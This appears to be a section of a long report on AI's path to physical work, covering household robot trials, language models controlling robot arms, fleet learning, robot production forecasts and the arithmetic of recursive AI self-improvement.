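A trial counted as a failure if the job was only nearly finished or if a person stepped in for safety. Figure set the scoring rules in advance, and the evaluators did not know which version of the policy they were judging. The robot had practised all three chores, but in other places and with other objects. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* stresses this because Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which could suggest that the robot had never been taught to make a bed.

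ifeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. Figure also tested a second policy with the same design and the same practice at the chores, but without the training on Index, and it succeeded 9 per cent of the time. The two policies differed only in the human video, so the video had a large effect. The previous model, Helix 02, needed twice as much practice data, gathered at the test site, to reach a similar success rate in that one place.

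This result counts against Brooks's claim that watching people is the wrong way to teach a robot, though only for some kinds of work. Brooks quotes Holson, who explains that towels suit robots because folding them takes little force, the fingers only have to open and close, a camera can show whether the grip is right, and an error of a centimetre or two doesn't matter. The same is mostly true of duvets and soft toys. Figure's test shows that a policy can apply a skill in an unfamiliar room, which many roboticists regard as the hardest problem for home robots, but it doesn't test whether the robot could light a match.

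Physical Intelligence attempted more difficult handling tasks from Holson's "Humanoid Olympics". The list has 15 tasks, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich, and an eight-year-old could do most of them. Within three and a half months of the challenge, the company's robots had managed ten. They succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and generally took four to ten times as long as a person. In January 2026 Holson issued a second list, which included hammering a nail and catching an egg, and by September nobody had announced a solution to any of its tasks.

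Scores for other general policies are similar. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a 57.4 per cent success rate on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Its biggest gain came on combinations of tasks that were not in its training data. These policies are still sensitive to details that a person would hardly notice. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that moving the camera, or changing where the arm or objects start, usually lowers their performance more than changing the lighting or background.

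### Language models with robot arms

Binder's argument predicts that a better general AI should also be better at operating robots, even without robot training. The first good test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as a model for computer work. It had strong spatial reasoning but was not specially designed for robots. Within days an OpenAI employee had connected it to a cheap robot arm and a set of paintbrushes, and on the fifth try it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, it was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of policies built specifically to control robots.

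Earlier language models mostly gave instructions for a robot policy to follow. Astra instead specifies the exact position the gripper should move to, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles needed to reach it. In one experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra then did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt.

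Astra does much worse when a job requires precise contact. Huxiu reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The first task allows an error of several centimetres. In the second, the piece catches on the rim, and a person would feel which way to nudge it. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with a sample this small, and it is what one would expect from Brooks's argument.

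The data company Toloka compared several ways of using Astra to control robot arms (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). Astra picked out the right object 90 per cent of the time when it looked through the cameras and directed the arms itself, while conventional control software managed 30 per cent. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on an easier version of the task. Its advantage therefore came more from watching what happened and adjusting than from planning.

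Each of Toloka's trials cost about $5, enough to pay a worker for ten minutes at $30 an hour, the wage Binder uses in his calculations. A person needs a few seconds to pick up an object. Astra also has to pause for seconds at a time between movements. Prices for a given level of AI performance fall quickly, so the cost may soon matter less than the delay. Zeyu Shen, a researcher at Princeton, points out that the model is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small policy of its own in case the connection failed.

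Models' spatial reasoning is still uneven. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models on several sets of questions about where things are. On one set, Google's Gemini 4 got 98 per cent right and Astra 96. On another, MMSI-Bench, which requires combining several images, Astra came first with 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and the weakest model 29. A robot in a cluttered workshop has to combine views in this way all the time, so the weakness in visual perception described earlier also hinders physical work.

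### Robots with jobs

Robots do best in workplaces arranged to suit them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed 14 practical tasks for Epoch AI and found that companies were already using robots commercially for several kinds of navigation and for warehouse picking. Most tasks that involved handling varied objects were still at the laboratory stage. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference partly to tolerance for error, since a ten-centimetre error is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

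The clearest success is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm that picks items from storage and packs them into compartments at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for a bottle or a bag of sweets. When it cannot handle an item, it calls a person. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent. DYNA Robotics has folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check, though the towels were uniform, unlike a family's laundry.

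Humanoid robots have fewer jobs. BMW used Figure 02 robots for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they put sheet-metal parts in place for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and helped produce over 30,000 cars. BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for them. This was real work, but it involved a single movement with familiar parts in a fixed place.

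The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots for a more delicate job, pushing connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which has long made them difficult for robots to handle. CATL reports 99 per cent reliability at human speed. If the robots are profitable, they have already disproved Brooks's prediction that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

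Assessments of how fast robots work compared with people differ a good deal. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that a humanoid sorting parcels took 4.31 seconds per parcel, a pace it describes as approaching a human's, and turned the barcode the right way up about 95 per cent of the time. Rivière and Denain watched an hour of unedited film of the same kind of work and judged the robot to be about four times slower than an average worker.

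Most humanoids aren't doing such work. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse take about 40 seconds to drop each box into a chute. Newer robots were twice as fast, but the manufacturer had to retrain the robot whenever the warehouse stocked a new product.

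### From a successful trial to dependable work

Moravec learned that buyers of mobile robots in the 1980s and 1990s routinely rejected a machine that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged itself in a corner or fell down the stairs, but forgave one that lasted six months before failing. At the pace of the BMW pilot, a robot would handle about 54,000 parts in six months, so it would need to succeed with 99.998 per cent of them to meet that standard.

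The same arithmetic applies to household chores on a smaller scale. Suppose Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms at its overall success rate of 56 per cent, and each room had 14 toys that it could independently mishandle. It would then handle each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time. To finish 99 per cent of rooms, it would have to handle each toy correctly 99.93 per cent of the time, making fewer than one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

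Few employers would insist on a robot that never fails if someone can fix its failures cheaply. The table uses the BMW pace of 72 parts an hour and assumes that a person needs two minutes to fix each failure and that failures never coincide.

| Success rate for each part | Average time between failures | Robots one person could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 2 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| 95% | 17 minutes | 8 |
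| 99% | 83 minutes | About 40 |
| 99.9% | 14 hours | About 400 |
| 99.99% | 6 days | About 4,000 |

A robot that succeeds 56 per cent of the time makes extra work for people, but at 99 per cent it replaces nearly all of their work. The Helix 2.5 result can therefore be a large scientific advance and still leave Figure without a dependable robot servant to sell, while CATL can already use a robot that fails once in a hundred times. These calculations don't include damage. Dropping a towel does no harm, but a robot that might drop a pan of hot oil needs a much better success rate.

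A large model like Astra could replace the person in the table. It is too slow and expensive to make every movement, but it could take over when a fast policy gets stuck. At a success rate of 99 per cent, a robot moving 72 parts an hour would need such help less than once an hour on average, which at Toloka's price of $5 a time would cost about $3.60 an hour. The model might not succeed, however, because the policy would probably get stuck on the tight fits and awkward contacts that are also hard for Astra.

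Experts disagree widely about how soon robots will close the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Alex Gajewski of the robotics laboratory Pantograph expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years. According to Understanding AI, the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades. Astra's sudden skill with a robot arm shows that progress in general AI can carry over to machines, which is a reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight than the record of robotics alone would justify. However, all of these forecasts also depend on factors other than software.

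Machines also wear out. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent its wire once a second would reach that number in under eight months of continuous work. When a wire fails, a person or another robot has to thread a new one through a cramped limb. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside an ordinary computer case.

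## How many machines could an AI direct, and how soon?

An AI in a data centre could direct far more robots than exist today. Anissimov wrote that connected robots could draw on a central AI as far as bandwidth and computing power permit, and today's systems suggest that both limits are high. Signal delay determines which parts of a robot's control the central AI can handle. Over the next few years, though, the supply of robots will probably be the tightest limit on an AI's physical work.

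### What has to stay on the robot

A robot that reacts too late drops things. *PhyAI* (2026) splits the delay between a sensor reading and the resulting movement into five parts:

delay = observing + sending + queueing + computing + starting the movement

A robot with its own onboard computer doesn't have to wait for the network or queue behind others, but a data centre has faster chips and spends less time computing. The total delays can be almost equal. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives an average delay of 196 milliseconds for a navigation model on a remote server and 204 for the same model on the robot's own chip. However, the remote connection had occasional spikes in delay, which made the onboard chip the better choice for following a moving target.

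A distant central computer could not run the fastest layer of a robot's control. In Figure's Helix 02, a controller sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the computer would have to be within about 100 kilometres of the robot for a signal to make the round trip in that time, even if the computation were instant. In practice this layer runs on the robot, where it can also stop the robot safely if the connection fails.

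The policy, which turns camera images into movements, can take a little longer. According to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), tasks with a lot of contact typically allow 33 milliseconds or less for each decision. A server in the same building might respond in that time, but a signal takes 60 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 6,000 kilometres away and back.

Engineers gain time by having the policy plan several movements at once. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of π0, a policy that a robot needs to query only twice a second. The robot can carry out one planned sequence while the server works on the next. But each plan is based on an earlier camera image, and with a delay of 200 milliseconds, a part on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre a second will have travelled ten centimetres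 since that image was taken.

Robot makers accept this risk because good chips are heavy and expensive and use a lot of power. Adamopoulos and colleagues found that a server reached over Wi-Fi answered up to three times faster than a chip small enough for a robot to carry. They also cite a finding that running the policy on board can cut a robot's working time per charge by up to 45 per cent.

Planning is the easiest part to run far from the robot. A large model can take several seconds to reason about each step, as *On-Device Robotic Planning* (2026) notes, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay hardly matters. Reflexes therefore usually run on the robot, the policy on the robot or a nearby server, and planning in a data centre that could be on another continent.

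### Data and compute for 1,000 robots

A thousand humanoid robots would be a large fleet today. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to introduce up to 1,000 over four years if trials starting in 2027 go well, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides measurements for a smaller fleet of 96 two-armed AgiBot robots, whose policies run in a data centre. Each request to the policy includes three small camera images, which total 0.45 megabytes before compression. The robots also send full recordings of their work for training, and about four minutes of recording takes up 1.58 gigabytes. The table scales these figures up, assuming two requests a second.

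| Data | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Images for the policy | 7.2 megabits per second | 7.2 gigabits per second |
| Movements sent back | 0.015 megabits per second | 0.015 gigabits per second |
| Recordings for training | 53 megabits per second | 53 gigabits per second |
| Total | 60 megabits per second | 60 gigabits per second |

The total is twice the capacity of the link that served the 96 robots, which is high for one site but not extraordinary. Nearly nine-tenths of it is training data, which can be sent later, when the link is less busy.

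The computing needs are also modest. Adamopoulos and colleagues served 64 robots from one server with four chips and met the deadline for 98 per cent of requests. At that rate, 1,000 robots would need 16 servers, or 64 chips. The 96 AgiBot robots used 48 older chips, which also trained the policy. At that ratio, 1,000 robots would need 500 chips.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If each could serve 16 robots, together they could run about 256 million. At the AgiBot fleet's ratio of two robots per H100-equivalent, they could run 32 million. These figures apply to small policies, most of them trained for a narrow set of tasks. A large model such as GPT-6 Astra costs far more to run, so at today's prices it could be used only when a robot got stuck.

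Faults are also frequent in large fleets. In one working day, 22 of the 96 robots had faults, and a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. The control software restarted only the affected robots, so the fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its working time. The researchers calculated that a fleet of 1,024 robots would be available only 29 per cent of the time if every fault forced the whole system to restart for five minutes. That calculation leaves out failures of the shared servers or the link, which would stop every robot at once.

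### What one robot learns

Central control also allows *fleet learning*. Every robot sends in recordings of its work, a computer uses them to train one shared policy, and all the robots then run the improved version.

The most demanding task in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was to pack a phone, a charger, a cable, a case and a manual into a box and close it. The robots began with a policy that people had trained through demonstrations and corrections, and it succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

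The policy learned to imitate movements from the successful attempts. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in training. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this search cut the success rate from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent.

With 96 robots, the success rate rose to 98.3 per cent. The researchers measured this on two robots that had contributed no recordings, so the skill carried over to other machines of the same model. People steering the robots remotely succeeded only 75 per cent of the time, which suggests that a policy need not be as clumsy as remote control.

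Fleet size made a large difference. Training with eight robots left the policy worse than when it started, perhaps because they had too few successes to cover the many ways of failing. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so a bigger fleet mainly provided more attempts. One robot might eventually have matched the fleet's result, but it would have needed 96 days to work as many hours as the fleet did in one day.

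The experiment taught one task at a time to one model of robot, and people still had to judge every attempt. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) applies the same idea to a general policy, which improves as a fleet of robots does a range of tasks. If that works broadly, data from a rare accident in one warehouse could improve robots everywhere.

### Directing people first

An AI can direct people before it has robots to direct. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought treat this as the first stage of an "industrial explosion", their term for a rapid increase in physical production driven by AI. This stage requires AI that thinks better, but not better robots. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and the AI would use the recordings to give each of them specific advice as they worked. It would also help whole factories run better and co-ordinate large projects, changing the plan as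 conditions changed.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage. They multiply three factors, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and round down.

| Change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers become as productive as the best in their firm | 2 | The best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Firms become as well run as the best | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
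| Office workers switch to manual work | 2 | A guess |

The difference between workers is the best-measured part. *AI's most important number has never been measured* cites a review by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch that covered 68 studies of actual output and 17 of work samples. In simple jobs, the standard deviation was 19 per cent of average output. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, therefore produces about 1.6 times as much as a typical colleague in simple jobs, and about twice as much in moderately complex ones.

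None of this shows whether advice can turn an average worker into the best in 700. Some of the difference comes from strength, health or years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. The second factor has a similar problem, since the best firms also have better equipment. Davidson and Hadshar allow for that by using two standard deviations instead of three. But good firms probably have better workers too, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice.

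The third factor could not apply worldwide, because in many countries manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Some industries also have little spare capacity. A steelworks that already runs day and night won't produce ten times as much steel even if its crew gets better instructions.

The gain is about 2.6-fold with the low end of each range and no extra workers, and nearly 15-fold with the high ends. An AI might gain still more by redesigning factories, an effect that comparisons between existing firms can't measure. Davidson and Hadshar present the work as a rough research note, and the tenfold figure is best read as a guess at the scale of the gain.

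There is little experience of AI managing people so far. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs put an AI agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired the baristas and ordered the stock. AJC's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, much of it spent on setting up. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

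One café is little evidence of what a later model could do. But the agent struggled because it didn't know the kitchen, and an AI that advised a million workers would need to know a great many workplaces.

### Robot production today

Better management raises what people can produce, but an AI needs machines to go beyond what people can do. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

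| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots show the fastest growth, but from the smallest base. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because these already have paying customers in inspection and security.

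Humanoid production has kept to its trend since then. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng toàn cầu*. At that rate, shipments double about every six months. AgiBot (2026) says it took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000.

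Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher total than Smart Analytics Global. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the country's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The firms may define "humanoid" differently, but they agree that nearly all of the robots come from China, which matters to anyone planning a fleet elsewhere. In late July, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, along with related parts, on security grounds.

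Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. That would mean the number doubles every 16 months, much more slowly than it does now.

### What sudden demand could do

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that buyers wanted as many as factories could make. They looked at earlier surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the yearly growth factor increased 2.2-fold. The growth factor increased about 1.4-fold for Soviet tanks, and 1.7-fold for American and European artillery shells after the invasion of Ukraine.

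For robots, they assume that the annual growth factor of production would rise 1.4 to 2.2 times. Production of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a 2.2-times rise would make it grow fivefold a year and double about every five months. The range leaves out two of their cases. The growth factor for synthetic rubber rose 4.65 times, but production started from almost nothing. The factor for small piloted drones, the product most like a robot, rose only about 1.2 times.

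Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but probably no one will order them to make robots. But a machine that could replace a manual worker would be worth more to buyers than anything on the list. We can't tell from history which difference matters more, so Denain and Rivière also examined what a robot factory needs.

Building a factory takes months or years, even with unlimited money. In China a rushed project takes six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about ten square kilometres of factory floor, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. This estimate assumes the target output of Agility Robotics'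 RoboFab factory, which is 10,000 humanoids a year. The factory makes only 150 to 500.

### The gear problem

Electric motors spin fast but turn weakly, so a robot's joints need *reducers*, precision gears that trade speed for turning force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries the load in joints such as the hips. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six:

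3,000,000 reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in robot elbows, set the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, since two million are made each year and each robot needs four. This limit is about 30 times the production of 2025, or five doublings, which would take two and a half years at the current pace. It assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. Force sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors to about 4.5 million. Cameras are not a constraint, since the world makes seven billion a year.

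Better hands would give robots the dexterity they most lack, but would also make them harder to mass-produce. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. This would be less of a problem if better software let robots manage with simple grippers.

Manufacturers can expand because reducers need far less precision than computer chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

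### The end of 2030

In the main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027. Setting up new factories and gear suppliers would take most of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth. The table gives the yearly production rate that could be reached by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
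| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Based on wartime growth rates alone, the estimate would be 10 to 30 million humanoids, but the need for factories and gears cuts it by more than half. Drones need neither, so Ukraine could start making them in workshops.

Even ten million humanoids a year would be a small number compared with the human workforce. Billions of people do physical work. Suppose two billion do, and suppose a robot matches a person's speed and skill but works 20 hours a day all year. It would work about 7,300 hours a year, as much as 3.65 full-time employees, so replacing everyone would take about 550 million robots. A year's production at the 2030 rate would replace fewer than 2 per cent of these workers. Some robots now work at a quarter of human speed, and at that pace each would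 replace only about one person.

Building 550 million robots at a constant ten million a year would take 55 years, even if none wore out. If production kept doubling every year after 2030, the total would pass 550 million in about 2036.

The scenario may be too slow for an AI-run economy, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers oversee the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. It may also be too fast, because it starts with robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, and today's robots are far from able to do that.

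## How far could an AI improve its own design?

The argument's fourth premise is that software, compute and machines can each help to make more of themselves. Software is the quickest to improve because new versions don't have to be manufactured. Writers call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about what the term covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that improves itself with no human help. For AI, the term can refer to writing better code for AI systems, training a successor, editing a running system, or designing better hardware.

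### What AI systems already do

AI agents already write and run much of the code behind new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

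Improving the training method itself is harder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models the code as it stood after 78 rounds of human improvement and let each spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster. People spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1 per cent, mostly on ideas that fail, so these models could compete with them only on small budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

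Besides writing code, training a successor means choosing the new model's design, its data and the behaviour that training will reward, then committing an expensive cluster of chips for months. AI now contributes to these choices. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, credits AI with "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. People still lead the work, though. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR's view of his company was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

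Editing a running system is closest to what Bostrom meant by "editability", but it hardly ever happens. A commercial model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Developers can retrain a model, but nobody understands a trillion weights well enough to rewrite a chosen part of its thinking. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI researchers might one day discover how to make models that update their own weights during use.

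AI has also begun to help design hardware. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's upcoming AI chips.

### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose a company's chips never change and AI does all of its research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers then look for further improvements, which are harder to find because the easy ones have gone. The outcome depends on the *returns to research*, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Total effort includes all the research that anyone has done so far:

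software efficiency ∝ (total research)^*r*

To double efficiency, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). After each doubling, the workforce is twice as large. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in workers gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling requires total research to grow 1.59-fold. The workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.7, total research has to grow 2.69-fold, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. At *r* = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. When *r* is above 1, progress speeds up by itself, and when it is below 1, progress slows down unless someone adds more hardware.

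The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

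When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. At *r* = 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 29 months. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the formula must eventually stop applying, either because *r* falls or because the software approaches a physical limit.

### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value implies a fairly gentle acceleration, but the range covers the whole table, from just over one year to nine thousand years.

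The range is wide partly because nobody measures software efficiency or research effort well. If progress has been steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have grown about threefold a year, which gives an *r* of 1, the dividing line. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all parts of development together. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

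These figures come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Returns could fall as the best ideas run out, or AIs doing research could explore ideas that people would never have time for.

The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true. Cunningham and colleagues allow for partial automation by multiplying three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

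returns to research × growth in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from multiple benchmarks. The first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5, meaning that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The second must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

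Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies away. Cunningham's team expects the gain per point to rise, however, and it probably already has, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

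### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If the hardware is fixed, doubling the number of researchers leaves each with half as much compute for experiments.

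If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, research speeds up only with the square root of the number of researchers, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.5 this is 1.12, so progress that would have accelerated now slows down. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, instead of above 1. If every researcher needs a fixed share of the chips to do anything useful, adding researchers achieves nothing.

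Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion through software alone. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must get bigger as the leading models do. It gave an elasticity close to zero, which would rule out such an explosion. Wu and Whitfill also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which describes the earlier findings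 as inconclusive.

The two models differ on whether experiments need less compute as software improves. If a doubling of efficiency halves the compute that each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the dividing line returns to *r* = 1. This fails if researchers can learn only from experiments on the scale of the largest current models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for that worry in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, which found that new methods had improved efficiency much more in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on such methods because they knew that bigger computers were coming. A company that didn't expect to get more chips would have reason to look for different methods.

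Good researchers can also learn more from the same number of experiments. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its own staff, Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent, which suggests that extra labour is still worth having even if it means running considerably fewer experiments. The survey doesn't show whether this would hold with a thousand times as much labour.

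Even without a shortage of compute, rapid self-improvement might last only a short time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a period in which AI improves some parts of the software quickly while the other parts limit the overall gain. This is Amdahl's law applied to cost, since eliminating half of the cost of training would only halve the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that controls a chip's arithmetic already uses half of the chip's capacity, even perfect code could only double the speed. Data might also limit self-improvement. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, and an AI can't always produce better data by thinking harder.

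### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR spent August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

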